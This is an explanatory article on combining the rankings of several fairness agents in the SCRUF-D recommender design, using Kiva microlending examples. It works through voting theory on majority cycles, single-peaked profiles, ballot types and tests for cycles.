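# Combining the rankings of conflicting fairness concerns when they form cycles or are not single-peaked

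## Background: fairness agents, votes and majority cycles

A recommender system is software that picks a short ranked list of items, such as films, jobs or loans, for one person from a catalogue too large to browse. It usually aims for accuracy, meaning that the list should match what the person is likely to choose. If accuracy is the only aim, some items can end up almost never shown. Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers, mostly in the developing world, has this problem. Lenders may have biases about who deserves support, and a list that copies their past choices copies the biases too. An accurate list is therefore not enough for Kiva, because its mission includes "global financial inclusion".

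Suppose a microlending site wants to promote loans from under-funded countries, large loans, and loans in neglected sectors of the economy, while still showing lenders what they like. *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2024) lists all three among the fairness concerns that could arise in microlending. They are illustrations and not Kiva policy, though interviews with Kiva's stakeholders give them some support. Their justifications differ. Promoting under-funded countries compensates borrowers for a disadvantage. Promoting large loans, above $5,000 in the paper's example, rewards results. Kiva's internal research found that these loans are often very productive because they go to cooperatives, but that lenders avoid them because each contribution makes a smaller difference. The paper classifies the sector concern as an "exogenous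 right", a claim based on a constraint from outside the system, such as fair-lending rules.

These concerns can conflict. A $7,000 loan to a cooperative in a country where loans fill quickly serves the loan-size concern but not the country concern. A $300 loan in a poorly funded country does the opposite.

### One agent for each concern

A recommender system can serve several concerns at once by giving each its own fairness agent, a piece of software that ranks items by a single protected feature such as country or loan size. The agents then vote on the final list alongside the ordinary recommender. Burke, Mattei and colleagues (2022) described this design, called SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic), in *Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation*. Social choice is the theory of turning many people's preferences into one decision. An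 earlier version, SCRUF, picked a single agent for each list and always combined scores by adding them. SCRUF-D allows other methods for both steps, and Aird, Farastu and colleagues later tested several.

A fairness agent's whole scoring rule may be "1 if the loan is in the health sector, otherwise 0". *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, a 2026 blog commentary, points out that these agents are not language models with a browser and a memory, as readers today might assume from the word "agent".

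Each agent consists of three functions:

- *Evaluation* takes the history of lists shown so far and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the history is fully fair by this agent's measure. Agents need not share a measure. In the Kiva example, a Health agent compares the share of health loans in past lists with their share of the inventory, while an Africa agent counts how many lists contained at least one African loan.
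- *Compatibility* takes the profile of the user who has just arrived and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how good an opportunity this user offers. The Kiva example uses the entropy of the user's past lending, a measure of how varied it is. Someone who has funded loans in many regions is a better prospect for an unfamiliar region than someone who has only ever lent in one.
- *Preference* takes an item and returns a score, higher for items that would help the concern. Sorting by this score gives the agent's ranking.

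When a user arrives, the recommender predicts a rating for each item and sorts the items into a list. The allocation phase then converts every agent's evaluation and compatibility numbers into weights that sum to one. The system can use these as voting weights or as the odds in a lottery that picks one agent. In the choice phase, a rule merges the rankings of the participating agents with the recommender's list, which is included whatever the allocation. The system then adds the finished list to the history used in the next round of evaluations.

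Burke and colleagues give an example with six loans and a recommendation list of three. The recommender's scores have a weight of 0.75, and the scores of one fairness agent, chosen by lottery, have a weight of 0.25.

| Loan | Recommender's score | Total with the Health agent | Total with the Africa agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Africa, agriculture, large | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| 2: Africa, health, small | 0.0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
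| 3: Middle East, clothing, small | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 4: Central America, clothing, large | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 5: Central America, health, small | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| 6: Middle East, clothing, small | 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

For the first user, the lottery draws the Health agent, which scores both health loans 1 and the rest 0. Loan 5 moves from a tie for third place to first (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475), ahead of loans 6 and 4, so the list has no African loan. When a second user with the same tastes arrives, the Africa agent's evaluation has fallen to 0.25. The lottery now favours that agent, and one of the two African loans, chosen at random, takes third place. By the time a third user arrives, every agent's evaluation is 1, including those of two further agents for gender parity and large loans, so no agent takes part and the recommender's list is unchanged.

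Setting this up takes work because people must write and tune the functions. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) describes SCRUF-D as the closest work to its own system but leaves it out of the experiments, because the agents' scoring functions and the voting step would have to be designed and calibrated separately for each of four datasets. People must also decide which concerns get an agent, since a voting rule can't make that choice.

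### Where the rankings stop fitting together

In the six-loan case, only one agent is ever combined with the recommender. When several agents contribute to the same list, Aird and colleagues warn that their rankings may also conflict with one another. Each agent ranks items related to its own feature high and unrelated items low. A gender-parity agent that is promoting women's loans ranks them high wherever the borrowers live, while a country agent ignores gender. Designers therefore cannot assume "consistency or single-peakedness across the different agents". The paper seems to use "consistency" loosely, to mean that the rankings broadly agree. Single-peakedness has an exact definition, which requires some terms from voting theory. Aird and colleagues base their warning on how the agents work and do not measure how often real rankings conflict badly enough to matter.

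Take five people who share an office and must set the thermostat to 18, 20 or 22 degrees.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 18 |

A *ballot* is what one voter submits, here a ranking such as 18, then 20, then 22. A fairness agent's ballot may also contain scores or ties. The *profile* is the full set of ballots for one decision, such as the table above. That table records only how many people chose each ranking, so it is what *Complexities of Majority Voting*, a teaching text, calls an anonymous profile. An anonymous profile is enough for most elections but not for SCRUF-D, where it matters which ballot came from the recommender, because that ballot is always counted and usually has the most weight.

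The *pairwise margin* of one item over another is the total weight of the ballots that rank it higher, minus the total weight of those that rank it lower. In the office every ballot weighs 1. Three people put 20 above 18 and two put it below, so the margin of 20 over 18 is +1. The margins of 20 over 22 and of 22 over 18 are also +1.

A *Condorcet winner* is an item with a positive margin over every other item. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such contests in the late eighteenth century. Here the winner is 20, although only one person in five ranks it first. The margins also give a complete majority order: 20, then 22, then 18. This order is transitive, meaning that whenever a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c.

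Majorities do not always behave like this. Let three other people vote on the same settings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Ben | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| Carla | 22 | 18 | 20 |

Ana and Carla put 18 above 20, Ana and Ben put 20 above 22, and Ben and Carla put 22 above 18. Each contest ends two to one, so whichever setting the office picks, two of the three people would both prefer a particular other setting. This is a *cycle*. Each ballot is consistent on its own, and the contradiction appears only in the majorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* uses the same pattern of rankings to show why a group's preferences can be hard to define. Because the pattern is symmetrical, the rankings alone give no reason to choose one setting over another. Any choice has to rely on something else, such as unequal weights, scores or a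 tie-break.

A cycle can be a problem for a recommender even when there is a Condorcet winner. Unlike an election for one seat, a recommendation list also needs a second and third place, and majority votes can't settle those places if the items competing for them form a cycle.

A majority cycle cannot form if one voter holds more than half the total weight and ranks everything without ties, because that voter's ranking is then the majority order. A designer could give the recommender that much weight, but the fairness agents' ballots would then have no effect under any rule that follows the majority order.

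### Single-peaked profiles and Black's result

A profile is *single-peaked* if all the items can be placed on a single line so that, on each side of a voter's favourite, that voter ranks items lower the farther away they are. Voters may have different favourites, but the same line must work for all of them. The five-person office's profile is single-peaked on the line 18–20–22, because those who like 18 best put 22 last and those who like 22 best put 18 last. Carla's ballot does not fit this line, because Carla wants the room properly warm and, failing that, would rather save fuel, which puts 20 last. No order of the settings makes the profile of Ana, Ben and Carla single-peaked, because each setting is last on one of their ballots, and a single-peaked ballot never ranks the middle of three items last.

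Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if a profile is single-peaked, no ballot contains ties and the number of voters is odd, then the pairwise majorities form a transitive order and so contain no cycles. The top item in this order is the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle when the voters line up by their favourites. It beats any item to its right because the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further left prefer it, and together they make up a majority. The same argument with left and right swapped covers the items to its left. When the winner is removed, the remaining ballots are still single-peaked on the shorter line, so the same argument finds second place and each later place. In the five-person office, the median voter is the one who likes 20 best.

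When the agents' rankings are not single-peaked, a majority cycle is possible but not certain. For example, if two more colleagues join Ana, Ben and Carla and both vote as Ana does, the majority order is 18, 20, 22, even though the five rankings are still not single-peaked. Without single-peakedness, there may be no item that can win a majority against each of the others. *Duncan Black*, Vlek's slides on the 1948 paper, quotes Black's remark that "this is by no means exceptional".

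Fairness agents are unlikely to meet Black's conditions. The office workers share a temperature scale and disagree only about the best point on it, but country, loan size and sector give the agents no common scale. Many agents also violate the condition about ties. For example, the Health agent scores every health loan 1 and every other loan 0.

Much of voting theory deals with people who misreport their preferences to get a better result. Single-peaked profiles are appealing partly because choosing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. This matters less in SCRUF-D, where a single organisation designs all the agents. Aird and colleagues therefore set aside collusion and strategic manipulation, on the ground that the agents are all "on the same team". A designer can then use a rule that would be too easy to manipulate in an election, and loses little when the median voter's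 protection against lying is not available. The assumption depends on who writes the agents. SCRUF-D has no built-in notion of fairness and could not detect an agent designed to make the lists less fair, so the safeguard has to be careful consultation with stakeholders before anyone writes an agent. If a site let outside groups supply their own agents, strategic voting would be a problem again.

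## Writing each fairness concern as a ranking

At Kiva, the consultation with stakeholders began with the staff. Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Faces of Fairness*, interviewed 23 employees from nine teams about how they apply fairness in their work. The researchers first tried to sort the answers by stakeholder: lenders, borrowers, the local partner organisations that support borrowers, and Kiva itself. Had that worked, a designer could have written one fairness agent for each group. But concerns and stakeholders did not match up one to one, so the researchers sorted the answers by the reasoning behind them and found four meanings of fairness:

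- *Consequences.* Kiva should do the most good, or take the least risk with lenders' money. It has an "impact scorecard" that rates loans by, among other things, their type and the poverty of the country.
- *Contract.* Everyone should have an equal chance of a loan, so people shut out of ordinary finance come first.
- *Character.* Lenders judge which borrowers deserve their money. Some do this comfortably and others dislike having to choose.
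- *Duty.* Kiva should follow the rules it owes to everyone involved, although the employees disagreed about which rules matter most.

These meanings often conflict. Kiva's internal research suggested that many high-impact loans are also high-risk, and when borrowers don't repay, lenders have less to lend again. One employee thought this conflict was a fallacy, because a lender who gets $25 back from a safe loan can lend it again and do more good in total. Equal opportunity also conflicts with lenders' tastes. Some lenders won't fund a beauty salon because it doesn't feel important to them. If Kiva pushes unpopular loans too hard, lenders may leave and take their money with them.

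A ballot is hard to write when people agree on the feature but disagree on the direction. Women have less access to finance than men worldwide, which is a reason to rank their loans high. But lenders on Kiva fund women's loans more readily than men's, which is a reason to rank men's loans high. Smith and colleagues describe similar choices about whether to show well-funded or under-funded loans first, and high-risk or low-risk loans first. In each case, the two possible rankings are exact reverses of each other. Two agents with equal weight who submitted them would cancel out on every pair of loans, so somebody has to choose a direction, or at least give one side more weight, before the vote.

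Designers can also use interviews to correct their guesses. One employee reported that loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia fill more slowly than loans in Africa, so an Africa agent like the one in the six-loan example might promote a region that needs less help than others. Aird, All and colleagues (2023) instead used data in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, where the country agent protects loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. They used only two agents but expect Kiva to need between 5 and 10.

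The interviews are a limited basis for those agents because the employees spoke for themselves rather than for Kiva, and could offer only impressions of how lenders and borrowers experience the site.

### Four reasons for promoting a loan

Burke and colleagues classify fairness concerns by four "logics", or kinds of justification, taken from the economist Hervé Moulin. These logics overlap with the meanings from the interviews but are a separate list. Moulin explains them in *Fair Distribution* with an old story about a flute that only one of four children can have. The loan examples below come from Burke and colleagues.

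| Logic | Why a child should get the flute | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous right | The child's father owns it | Fair-lending rules may require a site to show men's and women's loans in proportion to their numbers in the inventory |
| Compensation | The child has far fewer toys than the others | Lenders avoid loans with long repayment periods, which tie up their money, so the site recommends these loans more often |
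| Reward | The child worked hard to clean and repair it | Loans to large cooperatives do a lot for economic development, so the site promotes them |
| Fitness | The child plays the flute, and everyone enjoys the music | The site matches the risk of a loan to the risk that the lender will tolerate |

The logic matters because two concerns about the same feature can need different ballots. Aird and colleagues list seven possible concerns for Kiva, two of which involve repayment risk. One follows the logic of reward. Loans get exposure in proportion to their chance of repayment, so the ballot would put the safest loans first for every lender. The other follows the logic of fitness. Lenders with more tolerance for risk are shown riskier loans, so the ballot would vary by lender.

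Geography also appears twice in the list of concerns. The compensation concern for under-funded countries gives a fixed set of protected loans. The concern based on exogenous right requires the recommendations to cover every country. An agent serving this concern would have to favour countries left out of earlier recommendation lists, and those countries change as the site is used.

Different justifications can also produce the same ranking. Moulin points out that a college that admits students by their academic record may be rewarding past effort or predicting future success. A voting rule would treat the ranking of applicants the same either way. Designers therefore need to record the justification separately, or their successors won't know when the ranking no longer serves its purpose.

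### Two-level, graded and numerical ballots

Suppose the recommender has scored three loans for one lender. A Country agent protects loans from under-funded countries, and a Size agent protects loans above $5,000.

| Loan | Recommender's score | From an under-funded country | Above $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | no | no |
| b | 0.7 | yes | no |
| c | 0.4 | yes | yes |

The recommender's ballot is a, b, c. The simplest ballot for a fairness agent is a *two-level ballot*, which puts all protected items above all others and ties the items within each level. The Country agent's two-level ballot has b and c tied for first place, with a below them. The Size agent's ballot has c first, with a and b tied below it. These ballots include only the preferences that each concern requires. The Size agent ties a and b because its concern gives no reason to prefer a to b.

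A two-level ballot depends on a cut-off, so a loan of $4,900 counts the same as one of $300. A *graded ballot* avoids this by ranking items on a feature with many values. If loan a is $400, b is $900 and c is $7,000, the Size agent's graded ballot is c, b, a. Two loans tie only if they have the same value, and the agent can produce this ballot without the recommender.

However, a graded ballot no longer shows where the concern stops applying. Kiva's finding about productive cooperatives was about loans above $5,000, so it is no reason to prefer a $900 loan to a $400 one. On the graded ballot, this difference counts as much as the difference between b and c. Grading is better suited to concerns where every step along the scale matters, such as repayment risk, than to concerns with a natural threshold. The agents in the 2023 experiments were all binary, and Aird and colleagues named non-binary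 and continuous definitions of fairness as future work.

An agent can also submit *numerical scores*. In the SCRUF-D experiments, these are usually a fixed bonus for every protected item and zero for other items. With a bonus of 0.5, the Country agent gives 0.5 to b and c and 0 to a, while the Size agent gives 0.5 to c and 0 to a and b. *Rescoring* means adding these scores to the recommender's scores by weight, as in the six-loan example.

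Numerical scores preserve the size of differences, which rankings discard. The recommender would submit the ballot a, b, c whether its scores were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.9, 0.89 and 0.1, although in the second case b is almost as good as a and c is hardly worth showing. But with scores, someone must decide how many points of predicted interest a protected feature is worth. A bonus of 0.5 is large when scores run from 0 to 1 and small when they run from 1 to 5. In the 2023 experiments on Kiva data, Aird and colleagues set the country agent's bonus at 0.3 and the loan-size agent's at 0.6. They set the loan-size bonus higher because that agent had more difficulty reaching its target share of the recommendations, so the numbers did not mean that a large loan was twice as valuable as one from an under-funded country.

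Voting theorists usually prefer rankings because a ranking does not require anyone to know how much a voter gains from each item. Aird and colleagues suggest a compromise for the recommender, a *stochastic ranking*, which is a probability distribution over rankings from which the system can draw many different ballots. Two loans with scores of 0.9 and 0.89 might change places in nearly half of the draws, while a loan with a score of 0.1 would rarely come near the top. The collection of ballots would then retain some information about the size of the differences, even though each ballot is only a ranking.

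### Why the voting rules received cascaded ballots

Two-level ballots leave many ties. If an agent protects *k* of the *m* items on a list, its ballot orders only *k*(*m* − *k*) pairs. In the Kiva data, about 4% of loans count as large, and the recommender supplies 50 loans per lender. A list with that proportion has two large loans, so the Size agent's ballot orders 2 × 48 = 96 of the 1,225 pairs and ties the other 1,129. Even an agent that protects half the list leaves 600 pairs tied, or 49%.

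Ties are not a problem for rescoring, because it adds the bonuses to the recommender's scores, which differ for most items with the same bonus. Rules that work from rankings need a way to handle ties, and the choice of method affected the results in the 2023 experiments. Breaking ties at random orders the tied items without regard to the concern or the lender's interests.

Aird (2024), in a study that ran three agents with different definitions of fairness at once, therefore gave the voting rules *cascaded ballots*. A cascaded ballot uses two criteria in sequence:

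1. If one item is protected and the other is not, the protected item ranks higher.
2. If both are protected, or neither is, the item with the higher recommender score ranks higher.

For the Country agent, b and c are both protected, so they go above a. The recommender scores b at 0.7 and c at 0.4, so b goes first. For the Size agent, c is the only protected loan, so it goes first, followed by a (0.9) and then b (0.7). Rescoring kept the binary division into protected and unprotected items, with a fixed bonus of 0.5.

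| Voter | Two-level ballot | Cascaded ballot | Numerical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | not applicable | a, b, c | a 0.9, b 0.7, c 0.4 |
| Country agent | b and c tied, then a | b, c, a | a 0, b 0.5, c 0.5 |
| Size agent | c, then a and b tied | c, a, b | a 0, b 0, c 0.5 |

The recommender's ballot is the same in both systems, because its three scores are all different and leave no ties to break.

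Cascading makes sense because, if the Country agent is indifferent between b and c, the lender may as well see the more interesting one first. If no agent protects either loan in a pair, every ballot then lists the two in the recommender's order, so fairness doesn't make the order of that pair any worse for the lender.

But each fairness agent's ballot now includes part of the recommender's ranking. The Size agent's ballot ranks a above b, even though loan size gives no reason to. A reader of the ballot could not tell that c above a comes from the fairness concern while a above b comes from the recommender. In the 50-loan list, 1,129 of the 1,225 comparisons on the Size agent's ballot would come from the recommender.

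This changes what the voting weights mean. Suppose a designer gives the recommender half the weight and divides the other half among the fairness agents, expecting an even balance. When a fairness agent treats two items as equal, its weight now goes to the recommender's side. The recommender therefore has more than half the weight on most pairs, and all of it when no fairness agent distinguishes the two items.

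A cascaded ballot also inherits the recommender's biases. Aird and colleagues chose a recommendation algorithm known to favour popular items, to make a hard test for fairness methods. A cascaded Country ballot built on such an algorithm would rank the protected loans, those from under-funded countries, from most to least popular. These loans would move up as a group, but borrowers whom lenders tend to overlook would still rank below others from the same countries. To address this, a designer could break ties by funding rate instead, which would make the ballot graded within each level.

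### Ballots that change from one user to the next

The Country agent's two-level ballot is the same for every lender, as long as the loans and the list of countries stay the same. Its cascaded ballot can vary between lenders because it also uses the recommender's scores, which are specific to each lender. For a lender who is likely to prefer c to b, the cascaded ballot becomes c, b, a. The conflicts among the agents can therefore differ between lenders, even when the agents themselves stay the same.

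Some ballots, such as the Gender Parity agent's, also depend on what the site has already shown, whereas past lists change only the weight of the Health agent from the six-loan example. The Gender Parity agent compares the numbers of men and women in past recommendations with their shares of the database, then promotes loans to whichever gender is under-represented. In the six-loan example, only loan 1 has a male borrower and the first user's list contained three women's loans, so the agent's two-level ballot for the second user would put loan 1 above the other five. If later lists showed too many men, the ballot would put the other five above loan 1.

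An agent of this kind is one way to handle the disagreement about whether to promote women's or men's loans, since it can promote either as needed, but it does not settle what parity means. Historically, about 80% of Kiva's loans have gone to women. If the database had the same split, the agent would aim for four women's loans to every man's loan, not an equal number of each.

Some concerns can't be expressed well by ranking items one at a time. The Africa agent needs only one African loan per list, but its ballot ranks all of them at the top, even though a second one adds nothing by the agent's own measure. Aird and colleagues mention agents with preferences over whole lists as a possible remedy and leave them to later work.

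Individual fairness concerns the exposure of each item rather than of a group, so it needs another kind of ballot. A natural choice would be a graded ballot that ranks the least-shown loan first. *Integrating Individual and Group Fairness for Recommender Systems through Social Choice* (2025) extended the voting approach to include such concerns and found that individual fairness aligned with group fairness for some groups and conflicted with it for others.

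The hardest concern on Kiva's list to write as a ballot is that the loss of accuracy caused by fairness should be spread evenly among groups of lenders, because no feature of a loan corresponds to it. Aird and colleagues propose measuring the loss by comparing the list each lender received with the recommender's original list. For a lender whose recent lists differed most from the originals, the obvious ballot would copy the recommender's ranking.

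## Checking the rankings for cycles and single-peakedness

The same fairness concerns may or may not produce a cycle, depending on how a designer writes the ballots. In the three-loan example, the recommender ranks the loans a, b, c, the Country agent protects b and c, and the Size agent protects only c. If every ballot has a weight of 1, these two concerns can produce a clear majority order, an inconsistent set of ties, or a full cycle.

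### Two-level ballots follow a count

Start with the two agents' two-level ballots and leave the recommender out. An agent that protects both x and y ties them, and so does an agent that protects neither. Only agents that protect exactly one of the two items affect the margin:

margin of x over y = (agents protecting x but not y) − (agents protecting y but not x)

Adding the agents that protect both items to each bracket does not change the difference, so the margin is *s*(x) − *s*(y), where *s*(x) is the number of agents that protect x. In the example, *s* is 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c, so c beats b by 1, b beats a by 1, and c beats a by 2.

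These majorities cannot cycle, because the count falls with every win and so can never return to its starting value. This holds for any number of agents, however much their protected groups overlap.

The drawback is that most items tie. Two agents can only produce counts of 0, 1 and 2, so a list of 50 loans falls into at most three levels. The recommender has to order the loans within each level, and counting its ranking as a vote makes contradictions possible.

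### Adding the recommender

| Pair | Recommender | Country agent | Size agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b | tie | tie |
| b and c | b | tie | c | tie |
| a and c | a | c | c | c wins by 1 |

Loan a ties with b, and b ties with c, but c beats a. The majorities are no longer fully transitive, because two items that both tie with b should also tie with each other. This matters little in practice, since any list that puts c above a is consistent with the only win, and b can go anywhere.

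With equal weights, a recommender that ranks everything strictly, together with any number of two-level ballots, cannot produce a cycle of wins. The margin of x over y is now *s*(x) − *s*(y), plus 1 if the recommender ranks x higher or minus 1 if it ranks y higher. If the recommender ranks x higher, x wins only if *s*(x) is at least *s*(y). If it ranks y higher, x wins only if *s*(x) is at least *s*(y) + 2. An item therefore never beats another item with a higher count. In a cycle all the counts would have to be equal, and then every win would follow the recommender's order, which does not cycle. The result depends on equal weights, because the same three ballots do cycle if the recommender's ballot has a weight of 1.5.

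### How cascading creates a cycle

With the agents' ties broken in the recommender's order, the three ballots become:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | a | b | c |
| Country agent | b | c | a |
| Size agent | c | a | b |

The recommender and the Size agent rank a above b, the recommender and the Country agent rank b above c, and the two fairness agents rank c above a. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, as in the thermostat votes of Ana, Ben and Carla.

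The Size agent's vote for a over b and the Country agent's vote for b over c come from the recommender's order, not from fairness. Both pairs tied on the two-level ballots. Cascading adds one vote to the recommender's side in each pair, so a now beats b and b now beats c, while c still beats a.

The cycle also requires the protected groups to overlap. On a cascaded ballot, an agent reverses the recommender's order of two loans only when it protects the lower loan and not the higher one. With two agents and a recommender, both agents must reverse the same pair to outvote the recommender, which can't happen if no loan belongs to both protected groups. The majority order is then the recommender's ranking, so there is no cycle, but the fairness agents have no effect either.

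When two agents protect overlapping groups and the recommender's ranking has no ties, a cycle exists if and only if that ranking contains, from higher to lower, an item that neither agent protects, an item that exactly one protects, and an item that both protect. Loans a, b and c are the smallest example.

Designers can expect fairness concerns to overlap, and may welcome it. Burke and colleagues point out that promoting an under-served region might also promote an under-served economic sector, so one agent's work would help another agent's concern. But the loans that serve several concerns are also the ones that can complete a cycle in the rankings.

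### Graded ballots and May's experiment

Graded ballots can cycle without a recommender. A well-known example comes from May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, which argued that utility theory often fails to describe people's preferences because it requires them to be transitive. May presented 62 college students with three hypothetical marriage partners, whose descriptions appear in Bar-Hillel and Margalit, *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988):

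| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The partners rank A, B, C on intelligence, B, C, A on looks, and C, A, B on wealth. A student who always picked the partner who ranked higher on more features would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Seventeen students made these choices, and none made the opposite cycle. The other 45 ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

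Chance alone could explain why 17 of the 62 students produced cycles. If students tossed a coin for each of the three pairs, one in four would produce a cycle on average, or about 15 of the 62. The direction of the cycles is better evidence, because all 17 went the way May's explanation predicts. Coin tosses would produce cycles in both directions equally often, so the chance of 17 cycles all going the predicted way would be 1 in 131,072. But the choices were hypothetical, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the experiment as rather informal. Researchers also dispute whether individuals have intransitive preferences at all. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that unambiguous evidence is lacking.

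That dispute is about psychology and doesn't affect fairness agents. Software that compares items by counting features will cycle on May's three partners whatever the students were thinking. Three agents that rank loans by size, the country's funding rate and repayment length would also produce a cycle if three loans had this pattern of strengths.

A rule that requires a larger majority can still produce cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider someone who picks one option over another only if it is better on at least eleven of twelve features. Suppose there are twelve options, ranked from 1 to 12 on the first feature, and the ranking on each later feature moves the previous ranking's top option to the bottom. Then option 1 beats option 2 by eleven to one, option 2 beats option 3 by the same margin, and so on until option 12 beats option 1.

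### Profiles that fit no line

Single-peakedness rules out cycles when the ballots are strict (without ties). Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) give a short proof in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. On any line, one of the three is between the other two. Suppose it is y. More than half of the voters rank x above y, and more than half rank z above x, so at least one voter does both. That voter ranks z first, x second and y last, but a single-peaked ballot cannot rank the middle item last. The same argument works if x or z is in the middle.

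Black's result assumed an odd number of voters. With an even number, wins are still transitive but ties may not be. If two voters rank the items b, a, c and two rank them c, b, a, the rankings are single-peaked on the line a–b–c. Item a ties with c, and c ties with b, but all four voters put b above a.

The reverse does not hold, because many profiles fit no line and have no cycle. Elkind and colleagues report a theorem by Ballester and Haeringer that identifies everything that can go wrong. A profile of strict ballots is single-peaked if and only if it contains neither of these patterns:

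- *Three items, each of which some voter ranks below the other two.* The ballots of Ana, Ben and Carla are an example.
- *Two voters and four items.* One voter ranks a and d above b, and b above c. The other ranks c and d above b, and b above a.

The ballots a, d, b, c and c, d, b, a show the four-item pattern. Each voter's last choice must be at an end of the line, so a and c must be at the ends, with b and d between them. Each voter's top two choices must be next to each other, so d must be next to a for the first voter and next to c for the second. But d cannot be next to both, because b is also in the middle, so the ballots are not single-peaked. There is still no cycle, because both voters rank d above b and every other pair ties.

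The three-item pattern appears in every three-item cycle but can also occur without one. In the office example, the cycle disappeared when two more colleagues voted as Ana did, but the pattern remained.

A designer can often find the three-item pattern by checking only the last choice on each ballot. If three voters have three different last choices, no line makes all their rankings single-peaked. Agents that rank by unrelated features are likely to fail this test quickly, because few rankings fit any particular line. With ten items, only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings, about 1 in 7,000, are single-peaked on a given line.

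Single-peakedness can be extended from one line to two or more dimensions, so that each protected feature has its own, but these versions do not rule out cycles. Under one definition that Elkind and colleagues study, every profile of up to four items is single-peaked in two dimensions, and every profile of up to 256 items is single-peaked in four, so profiles that produce cycles also meet the condition.

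A hierarchy can rule out cycles. Suppose every set of items splits into two groups so that each voter ranks one group entirely above the other, though voters may disagree about which. With an odd number of strict ballots, the majority order is then transitive. Agents' rankings have this structure if each agent ranks one of two continents entirely above the other, then one of two regions within each continent, and so on down to single loans. A Size agent would usually break this structure, since large loans can come from either continent. A third continent can also break it, because agents that rank three continents the way Ana, Ben and Carla rank the temperatures produce a cycle.

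### Ties and the interval condition

The line test can be adapted to ballots that only separate approved items from the rest. In *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*, Elkind and Lackner (2015) call a profile of such ballots *possibly single-peaked* if its ties can be broken so that it becomes single-peaked. This is equivalent to the interval condition that the items can be placed on a line so that each voter's approved items form an unbroken block.

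On a single-peaked ballot, the top items form a block, however many one takes. Conversely, if an agent's protected items form a block, the system can build a single-peaked ballot by starting at any item in the block, ranking the rest of the block outwards from there, and then continuing outwards through the unprotected items.

Three agents that protect {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} respectively fail the interval condition, because whichever item is in the middle, one agent protects the two at the ends but not the middle one. Two agents protect each item, so all three items tie. Failing the condition does not matter here, since ballots never produce a cycle when all of them have only two levels.

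Passing it can be more misleading. Once ballots contain ties, even a possibly single-peaked profile can have a cycle. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, reproduce an example by Peter Fishburn:

| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | b, then a, then c |
| 2 | c, then b, then a |
| 2 | a, then b and c tied |

All five ballots can fit the line a–b–c, but the majority results form a cycle, in which a beats c by three to two, c beats b by two to one, and b beats a by three to two. The earlier proof relied on each majority containing more than half of the voters, so that any two majorities would share a voter. That condition fails here because only two of the five voters put c above b.

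Black's own definition is stricter and does prevent such cycles. It allows a tie only between two items on opposite sides of a voter's single favourite. Most two-level ballots don't qualify, because they tie far more than two items.

The three-loan example also passes the interval test, even though its cascaded ballots cycle. On the line a–b–c, the recommender's ranking is single-peaked, the Country agent's b and c form a block, and the Size agent's c is a block by itself. The example passes because the Size agent's tie between a and b could be broken to give c, b, a, and the majority order would then be b, c, a. Cascading instead gives c, a, b, which puts the middle item last and produces the cycle. A designer should therefore test the ballots that the voting rule will receive, after any tie-breaking.

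### Running the tests

The six loans from the Background show how to check for cycles. Suppose that, instead of a lottery drawing one agent, the Health and Africa agents both submit cascaded ballots for the first user, with the same weight as the recommender. Loans that still have equal scores stay tied:

- Recommender: 6, 4, then 3 and 5 tied, then 1 and 2 tied
- Health agent: 5, 2, 6, 4, 3, 1
- Africa agent: 1 and 2 tied, then 6, 4, then 3 and 5 tied

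First, compute the margin for every pair. Each cell below gives the margin of the row's loan over the column's loan.

| | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | | +3 | +1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| **4** | −3 | | +1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| **5** | −1 | −1 | | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **2** | +1 | +1 | −1 | | +1 | +1 |
| **3** | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | | +1 |
| **1** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The next step is to draw an arrow from each loan to every loan it beats and look for cyclic groups, which are sets where a path of arrows leads from every loan to every other. Standard graph algorithms find these groups in time proportional to the number of loans and arrows. Loan 6 beats 4, 4 beats 5, 5 beats 2, and 2 beats 6, so these four form a cyclic group. Each of them beats loan 3, and loan 3 beats loan 1. The majorities therefore put loan 3 fifth and loan 1 sixth, but they don't determine the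 top three, which are the only places the user sees.

Loan 2 completes the cycle because it is the only loan that is both African and in the health sector. Without it, the majority order would be 6, 4, 5, 3, 1.

Repeating the search with arrows in both directions between tied items finds ties that do not fit together, such as those among a, b and c earlier. It also finds groups in which every item ties with every other, and these are harmless.

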